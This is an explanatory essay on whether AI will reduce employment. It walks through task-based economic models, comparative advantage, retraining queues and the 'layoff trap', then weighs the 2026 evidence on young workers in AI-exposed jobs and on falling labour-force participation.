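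Employment rates may also have risen partly because technology was advancing slowly. The OECD reports that companies in the euro area held on to staff while growth was weak, which supported employment and reduced productivity growth. A rise in employment under those conditions is poor evidence about a period in which output per hour rises very fast. The American boom of the late 1990s is better evidence, but productivity grew about 3% a year then, far less than some people expect from AI.

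Yudkowsky did not think history settled the matter. He accepted the economist Robin Hanson's analysis, in which machines raise wages while they mostly help people do their jobs and lower wages once they mostly replace people. He was certain that the second stage had not begun in 2013, and he did not expect AI to contribute much to unemployment by 2028. He doubted that mass unemployment would come after that for a different reason. He thought that AI able to do nearly all human work would quickly improve itself far beyond human ability, and that people would then have much bigger concerns than jobs.

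## How would AI productivity gains create jobs, and when would they not?

Employment recovered in the United States, Germany and Japan because employers had work for people to do. Whether AI would leave such work depends on how productivity gains turn into jobs, which the hot dog example helps explain once it includes wages and prices.

Suppose each of the 30 people earns $10 a day. Twenty make hot dogs and ten bake buns, and together they produce ten meals a day. Each meal takes three days of labour and sells for $30, so the $300 they earn each day buys all ten. Then a machine halves the labour needed to make a hot dog. Ten people can now make the ten hot dogs, and the other ten hot dog makers lose their jobs.

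A meal now costs $20 to make. If sellers compete, the price falls to $20, and $300 buys 15 meals. Making 15 meals takes 15 hot dog makers and 15 bakers, so everyone has a job again. Five of the ten people who lost their jobs go back to making hot dogs, and five learn to bake.

If the machine's owner has no competitors, she can keep the price at $30 and make $100 a day in profit. If she spends that profit on a gardener and music lessons, it pays the wages of ten people in new jobs unrelated to hot dogs.

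Both versions assume that people keep spending $300 a day, which is not guaranteed. The 20 people who kept their jobs earn $200 a day between them. At the new price that buys ten meals, which take 20 people to make, so this economy could stay as it is with ten people idle. Employing those ten would take spending beyond these wages. The displaced workers could live on savings, the owner could spend or invest her profit, or a central bank could cut interest rates so that other people borrow more.

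The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that the amount of work is fixed, as if people would only ever want ten meals, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Some economists unfairly accuse everyone who expects AI to cause unemployment of this fallacy. Someone can believe that people's wants are unlimited and still expect machines to do the work of meeting them.

### What history supports

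The move out of farming is the best-known case of this mechanism. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) examines the decades when American farmers began to use horse-drawn reapers and harvesters. Between about 1850 and 1870, workers' share of the income from farming fell from 33% to 17%. Farming made up a third of the economy, so this could have greatly reduced demand for labour. But industry was growing and paid out much more of its income in wages, 47% in 1850 and 55% by 1890, and total demand for labour rose.

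The number of jobs can also grow when millions more people want to work. About 18 million American women were working or looking for work in 1950, and about 66 million in 2000. If the number of jobs had been fixed, unemployment would have risen sharply, but it was 5.3% in 1950 and 4.0% in 2000.

This is strong evidence that the number of jobs isn't fixed, but weaker evidence about how machines affect employment. A woman who takes a job spends her wages, which helps employ someone else, whereas the income from a machine goes to its owner, who may spend less of it.

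### Tasks that machines take and tasks that people gain

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model explains why some machines raise the demand for labour and others lower it. They treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, requires design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Machines do some of these tasks and people do the rest. The total that employers pay in wages, which is their measure of labour demand, is:

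wage bill = value added × labour's share of value added

Automation affects both value added, which is the income that production generates, and labour's share of it. It lowers labour's share because machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). It also raises value added because machines do those tasks more cheaply, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

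In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks in an economy that produces $100 billion, and machines then take over five of those 60. Value added has to rise by 9.1% (60 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.091) to keep the wage bill at $60 billion. The growth rates in this table are invented.

| | Before | Very good machines | Mediocre machines | Mediocre machines and new tasks |
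|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added ($bn) | 100 | 115 | 103 | 103 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Wage bill ($bn) | 60.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 61.8 |

In the model, very good machines raise the demand for labour by more than 5%, while mediocre ones lower it by more than 5%. The model does not determine whether that fall would mean lower pay, fewer jobs or some of each.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre automation "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which replaces staff without saving much or serving customers well. On this view, an AI system that is barely cheaper than a person threatens jobs more than a far more productive one, as long as people have other tasks to move to. Machines also save more where workers are scarce and expensive, which may be why robots seem to have done less harm to jobs in Germany and Japan than in the United States.

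New tasks have been a large source of jobs. About half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But the balance has shifted against workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate these annual effects on US labour demand:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in output per person | 2.4% | 1.54% |
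| Growth in the wage bill per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks made up for almost all the displacement in the earlier period and half of it in the later one, when output also grew more slowly. These estimates are indirect, because nobody counts tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo look at industries where labour's share fell by more than wages and the cost of capital can explain, and attribute the difference to automation. Some of that difference may come from offshoring or from employers' greater power over pay.

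### Faster growth can raise or lower unemployment

Even if total demand for labour rises, people may spend more time between jobs. *Growth and Unemployment* (Aghion and Howitt, 1994) showed that faster growth can lower or raise unemployment. An employer who creates a job pays to recruit someone now and earns the money back over years. If productivity is growing faster, each job will earn more, so employers create more of them. But if growth comes from new technology that makes existing jobs obsolete, jobs end sooner and more people are looking for work at any time.

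The flow formula, *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*), gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% at the job-loss rate of 1.5% a month and the job-finding rate of 35% used earlier. If obsolescence raises job loss to 2% and the job-finding rate doesn't change, unemployment rises to 5.4%. To keep unemployment at 4.1%, employers would have to create enough jobs to raise the job-finding rate to 47%.

Productivity growth may also affect workers differently depending on their training. *The impact of TFP growth on the unemployment rate* presents a model in which faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, lowers unemployment for people who receive training and raises it for unskilled people who do not. The model reproduces an overall fall in unemployment estimated from data on rich countries. Those data cover technologies that spread slowly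 and left many tasks to people, so we cannot tell from them what AI would do.

### If AI can do the new tasks too

Every step so far relies on people having other work to move to. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark used working horses to show what happens when there is none. Their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still pulled ploughs and carts. The internal combustion engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million working horses. Clark argued that employers would have kept every horse at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

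The comparison has limits because people, unlike horses, can learn new trades, buy shares in the companies that make the machines, and vote. Of these, only learning a trade would keep them in work. Enhancing people with technology would not necessarily do so. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* points out that engineers could now design a robotic rig to strengthen a horse, about a century after the Model T, but a plain car would be much cheaper.

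The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that people have something to offer even to a trading partner who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 legal letters or draw up ten care plans, and a person can do one of either. In the time it takes to draw up one care plan, the AI system could write ten letters, but the person could write only one. So the person should draw up care plans and leave the letters to AI.

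The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it does not determine what the person will earn. Suppose the AI system needs six minutes for a care plan that takes a person an hour. If an hour of AI time costs $300, the system's plan costs $30, so an employer would pay the person up to $30 for that hour. If an hour of AI time falls to $30, the most an employer would pay is $3. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Predictions of high wages based on this argument therefore depend on AI time staying expensive, perhaps because chips and electricity remain scarce.

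Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model applies this reasoning to the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises his results, machines eventually do all the "bottleneck" tasks, those without which the economy cannot keep growing. A person's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, but labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power expands. For example, if total wages stay at 60 while output rises from 100 to 10,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6%.

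This is less bleak than what happened to horses, but the floor applies only to the total, so any particular person could still have to take a much worse job.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to that point and find that wages may show little sign that it is coming. In their model, work consists of very small tasks, and machines automate those that need the least computation first. Tasks complement one another, so when machines make some of them abundant, the tasks that still need people become more valuable.

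In one of their examples there are ten units of capital for each worker and tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, their equations become:

output = (Φ<sup>5</sup> / 10<sup>4</sup> + (1 − Φ)<sup>5</sup>)<sup>−1/4</sup>

wage = (output × (1 − Φ))<sup>5</sup>

These hold until Φ reaches 10/11, or about 91%. The table gives their values, with output and wages both set at 1 before any automation.

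| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do 83% of tasks, then fall by three-quarters before machines can do 90%. At first people are scarce, because nothing can replace them in the tasks they still do. Near the end, the whole workforce is doing the few remaining tasks and is no longer scarce. When those tasks cannot employ everyone, people and machines compete for the same work and earn the same return.

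If this is right, two centuries of rising wages are poor evidence about the last stage of automation, because a worker in the 80% economy would also have good reason to think that machines raise wages.

The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, and wages rise when each person has more capital to work with. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If many tasks are automated in a burst and the remaining hard ones take much longer, wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In simulations where that takes 20 years or five, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as it would otherwise.

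"Collapse" here means a return to the wage people would earn with no automation. Restrepo puts the floor for total wages higher, at their level just before AGI.

The two task models also disagree about new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on new tasks in which people have the advantage, while Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old abilities. For example, writing prompts for a chatbot, which looked like a new occupation, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines have all those abilities, they can do the new job as soon as it exists.

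The most serious objection is that some tasks may remain impractical or impossible to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, take machines an enormous amount of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model and finds that people can keep their jobs. If computing power is limited, this only requires that automating those tasks take a very large amount of it. If computing power grows without limit, at least one of the tasks has to be impossible to automate, which is a much stronger requirement.

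*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people will have to decide what AI should do, check the results and take legal responsibility for them. The argument is more convincing for legal responsibility than for checking, because a law can require a human to be responsible. AI might learn to check results, and a few people might be enough to supervise a lot of output.

Societies could also choose to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Nobody knows whether people would pay for enough human priests, teachers and musicians to employ most of a country.

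### How a fall in wages would appear in the statistics

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, everyone works whatever the wage, but real people have reservation wages, the lowest they would accept. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 prime-age adults, 150 have a reservation wage of $8 an hour or less, 200 between $8 and $12, 250 between $12 and $16, and 320 between $16 and $25. The other 80 would not work even for $25. In this example, 4% of those willing to work are between jobs at any time.

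| Going wage | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 883 | 37 | 80 | 4% |
| $16 | 576 | 24 | 400 | 4% |
| $12 | 336 | 14 | 650 | 4% |
| $8 | 144 | 6 | 850 | 4% |

When the wage falls from $25 to $12, more than 500 people stop working, but the unemployment rate does not change because they have no reason to look for jobs they would not take. The effect would show up as pay and participation falling together, as in the wage test for prime-age men.

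In practice, unemployment might rise first and turn into non-participation later. Someone who has just lost a $25 job may spend months looking for another, and counts as unemployed during that time. A minimum wage above $12 would also add to unemployment, because people willing to work for $12 would keep looking.

Reservation wages also depend on what other income people have. People with no savings or benefits would take the $8 job and still be poor. If governments shared out the profits from AI, more people would stay at home, some of them gladly.

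### If change outruns adjustment

Even if there are enough jobs in the end, displaced people may not reach them in time. Levy Yeyati's model, in which 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good after a slow transition and 26% after a fast one, describes retraining as a queue. Let *U* be the number of people waiting, *Z* the most the system can move into new jobs in a year, and 1.26 the yearly rate at which people finish when there is no queue. The number who find new work each year is then:

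*Z* × (1 − e<sup>−1.26 *U* / *Z*</sup>)

When hardly anyone is waiting, retraining takes about nine and a half months on average. In the main scenario, *Z* is 2.6% of the workforce. If 5% of the workforce is waiting, the same formula gives an average wait of about two years.

People who give up looking for work go onto disability benefits or retire. Fast adoption also discourages people by pushing many of them into the remaining occupations at once, which lowers pay there.

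The slow and fast transitions differ most in their worst year, when AI displaces 2.6% of the workforce (about 4.5 million Americans) on the slow path and 8.75% (about 15 million) on the fast path. The fast-path figure is roughly six times the yearly number in the latest US survey of displaced workers.

When an employer replaces a worker, the queue for jobs grows, but the employer does not pay for the losses this causes others in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra displacement at the peak of the slow path costs the displaced worker 1.22 years of average earnings and everyone else in the queue a combined 1.29 years. Employers may therefore automate too early even if they compensate their own staff.

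The faster path also brings cheaper goods sooner. In his main scenario, it is worth it only if AI raises labour productivity by a further 7.2%, counting the value of free time to those who stop working, or by 12.0%, counting market output alone. He compares this with OECD scenarios from 2024, which imply gains of about 4% to 9% over ten years. AI has improved a lot since then, so those scenarios may be too low.

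*Z* is an assumption and may be far too low, since most people who change jobs never enter a training programme. In October 2026 alone, 1.87 million unemployed Americans found work, which suggests that 4.5 million a year is manageable. But many of them were returning to the kind of work they had done before, an option that people displaced by AI would not have. The model also assumes that AI neither creates nor destroys jobs in the occupations that take people in. If AI were also spreading in those occupations, the queue would be longer.

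### If lost wages reduce spending

In the hot dog economy, the 20 people who kept their jobs could not buy enough meals to employ the other ten. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that companies could foresee such a shortfall in demand and still be unable to prevent it.

If a worker costs $100 a day and an AI system does the same work for $30, replacing her saves the company $70 a day. Suppose she finds other income of $30 a day and would have spent half of the missing $70 on this industry's products. The industry then loses $35 a day in sales. If it has ten similar companies, her own employer loses only $3.50 of that, and the other nine lose the rest.

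Each further replacement costs more to set up. A company acting alone keeps automating until that cost reaches $66.50, while ten companies acting together would stop at $35. Competition therefore leads them to automate almost twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

Now suppose AI costs $80, so that replacing the worker saves only $20. Each replacement loses the industry $35 in sales, so the companies together would earn the most by replacing nobody. But a company that replaces a worker saves $20 and loses only $3.50 in sales itself, so all of them automate and all of them earn less. A company that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, without saving anything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a universal basic income would help people live but would not change this incentive, and that only a tax on each automated task would remove it. In the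 example the tax would be $31.50, which is the amount of sales that each replacement loses for the other companies.

The basic model has one industry, one period and fixed wages, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall or owners spend some of their profits there, the problem shrinks but usually remains. With AI at $30, owners would have to spend half of their gains in the same industry to remove it.

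The model covers only one industry, which is a bigger weakness than the paper admits. The paper calls its estimate cautious because laid-off workers also spend less in other industries, but owners spend and invest in those industries too, which creates jobs there. The basic model also has no slump in production. Companies make as much as before and sell it at lower prices, so the lost spending reduces profits without causing a second round of layoffs.

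The best answer to the argument is that a government or central bank can replace the missing spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and the owners of capital save much of their income. If policy does not react, AI moves income from workers to owners, spending falls and the economy enters a slump with high unemployment. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Companies invest more at first, and workers consume more later because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

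Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. When AI first spreads, real wages have to fall to keep everyone employed. Employers seldom cut pay in cash terms, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the central bank must choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, weak consumer spending may require interest rates below zero, which a central bank cannot easily impose because people can hold cash instead. Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour would help with both difficulties. Fornaro and Wolf think policy determines whether there is a slump, and they do not predict one.

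This remedy works only if some tasks remain that only people can do, as Fornaro and Wolf assume. It keeps people employed partly by temporarily lowering their real wages. If those wages fell below what many people would accept, participation could fall even while the central bank prevented unemployment.

### If AI wins the vacancies

Employers may have plenty of openings but fill them with AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems and 300 people apply for jobs at 25 companies. People need time to find openings, while each AI system applies to five companies every period. Companies hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and dismiss a person when replacing them with AI saves at least as much as the dismissal costs.

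When AI costs 70% of a human wage, companies dismiss about 22 people in a typical simulation run, and 94% of them eventually find another job. Yet unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI, and 12 fewer people have jobs. Dismissed workers who find new jobs fill openings that other people might have had, and AI systems fill many of the remaining openings.

Tracking only those 22 people would miss much of the damage, just as tracking only existing factory workers in Germany would miss the young people whom factories with robots never hired.

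Employment falls by much less than the number of jobs AI fills. Because AI is cheap, companies expand from 250 positions to 312, and AI systems fill about 107 of them. Roughly 62 of those 107 are new positions, 34 had been vacant, and only about 12 would otherwise be held by people.

More expensive AI does more harm to employment. When AI costs exactly as much as a person, companies dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points because companies have little reason to expand and AI still fills many of the openings. This resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's warning about so-so technologies, although the mechanism is different.

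How strongly sales respond to lower prices matters just as much. Unemployment rises by 7.2 points if a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.5%, but by only 0.7 points if it raises them by 4%, because companies then grow enough to employ both people and AI. Similarly, all 20 hot dog makers would have stayed in their industry if the cheaper meal had doubled sales instead of raising them by half.

Fofanah warns that the figures describe a mechanism and do not forecast real unemployment. Wages in the model are fixed, so people cannot win jobs back by accepting less, and companies get none of the income from AI back as spending. The model also starts far from any normal economy. It has 250 positions for 300 people, so at least one person in six would be out of work even if people filled every position, and about 28% are unemployed before AI arrives. An economy with one vacancy for every unemployed person,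 as in the United States in late 2026, would have more room to absorb the new applicants, at least at first.

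## Has AI already reduced employment or participation?

Economic models can only describe how AI might cost jobs, but by late 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, economists also had some evidence of AI's actual effects. The argument that AI could cost jobs assumes large productivity gains, so it matters whether any have occurred.

### Productivity and pay in 2026

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output in this sector, which makes up about three-quarters of GDP, grew at the same rate while hours worked did not change, as one would expect if AI were taking over some of the work.

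But a single quarter is weak evidence, and a month earlier the BLS had put the figure at 3.6%. Over the full year, output per hour rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. If growth had stayed at 1.5% after 2019, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. The improvement only brings growth back to about its postwar average, and many forecasts of mass unemployment assume much faster growth.

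Labour's share of output was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks and labour's share falls. It also fits companies raising their profit margins for other reasons, and labour's share had been falling for two decades before AI chatbots appeared.

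For now, building AI systems also employs people. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

### How researchers measure exposure to AI

No official survey records whether AI has taken over someone's work, so researchers rate occupations by how much of the work AI could do. The most widely used ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, score each task in an occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring 0.5. The clerk's exposure, which is the average score, is (4 + 1) / 10, or 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by exposure and usually divide them into fifths.

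These ratings describe what a model could do, whether or not any employer uses it. They reflect judgements about the language models of 2023, so they may understate how exposed jobs are to newer systems. An alternative is to look at what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Anthropic sorts these conversations into automation, where Claude does the task, and augmentation, where it helps the user do it. But the records cover only Anthropic's users.

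### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The paper follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Overall employment in these firms grew, but young workers in jobs exposed to AI did badly.

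| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25 | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

If young people's employment in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in other occupations, it would have been 110% of its 2022 level. It was 89%, which is 19% lower. The gap has kept growing since July 2025, when it was 15%. Employers are hiring fewer young people for these jobs, but those already in them are not leaving at a higher rate than before.

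Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some good reasons to suspect AI. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, but has held up where Claude mainly helps people do their jobs. The gap remains after they exclude technology firms and adjust for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked.

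Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among firms in the data since 2018, young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points less after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at reproducing the written knowledge that universities teach. It may also correctly remove effects unrelated to AI, such as the harm that the pandemic did to students' education.

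The relative decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022. AI can't have caused that reversal, though it could have caused the further 17-point fall since then.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true figure could be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the same research, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. Part of it comes from changes to the survey's population weights.

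### The same pattern in earlier recessions

To test how unusual the pattern is, Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, look for it in public data going back to the 2001 recession. They compare exposed with other jobs among young workers, and then subtract the same comparison for older workers:

*R* = ln(young exposed / young other) − ln(older exposed / older other)

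A fall in *R* means that exposed jobs did worse among the young than among older people. The subtraction removes changes that affect exposed jobs equally at every age. In official data on employers in 21 states, their estimates imply these changes in employment between 2021–22 and the end of 2025:

| | Most exposed fifth of industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
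| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

*R* fell by 0.178, a relative loss of about 16% for young workers. It fell by 0.168 after the 2001 recession and by 0.193 after the 2008–09 recession, both before chatbots. So employers can cut entry-level jobs in these industries for reasons unrelated to AI.

In both earlier episodes, though, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, while this time their employment seems to have held up. Meng and Chen also find that the recent fall is outside the usual range for periods without a recession, and there has been none since 2022. Something unusual seems to be happening to young workers, but these data can't show whether AI is the cause. The monthly household survey gives a relative loss of about 12% when calculated from national totals, but only 2% when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

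### Do companies that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI explains the decline in entry-level jobs, companies that use it should have cut those jobs more than companies that don't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark because the national statistics office can link surveys to records of everyone's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and journalists.

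Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but employers that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. They hired and dismissed about as many people as similar employers that did not encourage it. Workers who used chatbots earned about the same as comparable workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2%.

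This is the most direct evidence against AI as the main cause, but it has three weaknesses. Around 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, so both groups contained AI users. The records end in December 2024, so they are poor evidence about newer systems that can carry out whole projects. Some employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them soon, and the comparison would count those employers as not having adopted AI.

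Humlum and Vestergaard did find that work was changing. Most chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, and 17% of users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few moved to raise average earnings.

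Company-level evidence from the United States is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger that finds declining junior employment at companies that adopt generative AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identify adopters from job adverts, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reliably show who uses chatbots. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, instead measure what 21,559 companies spend on AI. At the heaviest spenders, employment grew by about 10% after adoption and entry-level headcount by 12%. There was little change at light spenders.

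Companies that are already growing may buy more AI, so this does not prove that AI created the jobs. Ramp, which employs two of the three researchers, sells the payment services that recorded the spending. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues found a similar rise in employment and sales among French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, before generative AI. Employment grew at firms that used AI for computer security and fell at firms that used it for administration. But a company that grows by taking customers from its rivals may not increase the country's total number of jobs.

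Managers report little effect so far. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, summarised by AI News (2026), more than 90% of firms reported no change in headcount due to AI over three years. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, and that firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

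### What a comparison between occupations misses

A gap between exposed and other jobs is not a count of lost jobs, for the same reason that the gap between robot-using towns and other towns is not. Imagine an economy with 1,000 exposed jobs and 1,000 others. All four of these outcomes produce the same gap:

| What happens to people who miss out on exposed jobs | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Total jobs |
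|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take other jobs | −100 | +100 | 200 | 0 |
| They stop working | −200 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| They stop working and spend less | −250 | −50 | 200 | −300 |
| Cheaper services create new work for them | −50 | +150 | 200 | +100 |

As with the towns, the comparison doesn't capture a fall in total spending that affects both groups. If people take other jobs, the comparison counts each of them twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain elsewhere. Comparing young with older workers has the same limitation.

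The Budget Lab at Yale avoids part of this problem by looking at the whole labour market. It tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, which should change unusually fast if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that by June 2026 the mix was changing much as it had when computers and the internet spread, and that the Lab still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

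But the occupational mix describes only people who have jobs, so it would not change if every occupation shrank by 5%. Data on where people go when they do not get a job exposed to AI are therefore more useful for the argument about jobless adults.

### Where do young people go instead?

In the ADP data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in exposed occupations, grew by 10% in other occupations and fell by 2% overall. That is closer to the first row of the table than to the second. Many young people who would once have gone into customer service or programming seem to have taken other work. But employment grew in every older age group, so the young still fell behind.

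An upper limit on the number of people missing from work is about 1.4 million. The exposed occupations employed 57% of this age group's workers in 2022. With 10% growth they would have reached 63% of the group's 2022 employment, but they fell to 51%. The estimate applies that 12-point shortfall to the roughly 12 million Americans of that age with jobs. It assumes that the whole country resembles the ADP sample, that AI caused the entire gap and that nobody took another job instead. Counting only the 2% fall in total employment gives about 240,000.

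Official data make the higher figure hard to believe. In October, only 778,000 unemployed people of any age were looking for a first job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, up from 702,000 in August. That count excludes graduates who had a job as students, because they are classed as returning to the labour force. But if hundreds of thousands of people had given up looking, participation among people under 25 should have fallen sharply, and it fell by only 0.27 points, or about 100,000 people, from December 2025 to June 2026.

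Some young people may be staying in education longer, which would not show up as unemployment. The best evidence would come from following individuals over time, and especially from the share of young people who are neither working nor studying. Payroll records can't provide that, because they leave out people nobody has hired.

The New York Fed put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.8% in early 2025, well above the rate for all workers. Recent graduates usually have the lower rate, but the reversal began before ChatGPT. A comparison by Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, which Meng and Chen cite, finds weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees, and AI is not an obvious explanation for the weakness among those without degrees. In the ADP data, AI-exposed occupations that employ few graduates also lost young workers, and the gap in those occupations extends to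 people as old as 30.

So far, AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations without leaving many of them out of work. It is unclear whether the jobs they took instead pay as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations, but they do not compare young people's earnings with what they would have earned in the jobs they missed.

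Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI, but they found no such increase among young workers in their own data.

### Did AI cause the 2026 fall in participation?

AI can explain little of the fall in US participation during 2026, though some people thought the fall showed workers giving up because of AI. In June alone, 720,000 people left the labour force (Gioino, 2026, *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%, the lowest in 50 years*). But revised population estimates and ageing account for about 60% of the fall up to June, and most of the rest had reversed by the autumn.

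The fall in participation does not match AI's apparent effects by age either. AI appears to have affected people aged 22 to 25 most, but participation fell more among people aged 55 to 64 (0.68 points up to June) than among those under 25. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have done about as well as those in other occupations. The employment rate among prime-age adults was 80.9% in January and, according to Berger, 80.7% in November.

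Job losses by industry do not match AI exposure much better. Indeed Hiring Lab expects AI to affect information, finance, and professional and business services most. From August to October, information lost 33,000 jobs and finance lost 13,000, but professional and business services gained 108,000, so the three together grew by 62,000. Total employment in an industry can hide losses in particular occupations, so these figures don't rule out AI as a cause of individual layoffs. But they are not what one would expect if AI were pushing large numbers of office workers out of the labour force.

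There are also too few discouraged workers to affect the participation rate much. Even if AI had caused all 448,000 of them to stop looking for work, the rate would be only 0.16 percentage points lower.

Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab told Gioino that the June fall reflected a shortage of workers, as baby boomers retire and immigration falls, but she expects AI to cause trouble later. In its more disruptive scenario, her team projects that the combined unemployment rate in those three industries will rise from 4% in 2025 to 12% in 2032, even as the labour force shrinks by 5.9 million. The gains in professional and business services suggest that the disruption had not started on anything like that scale by late 2026.

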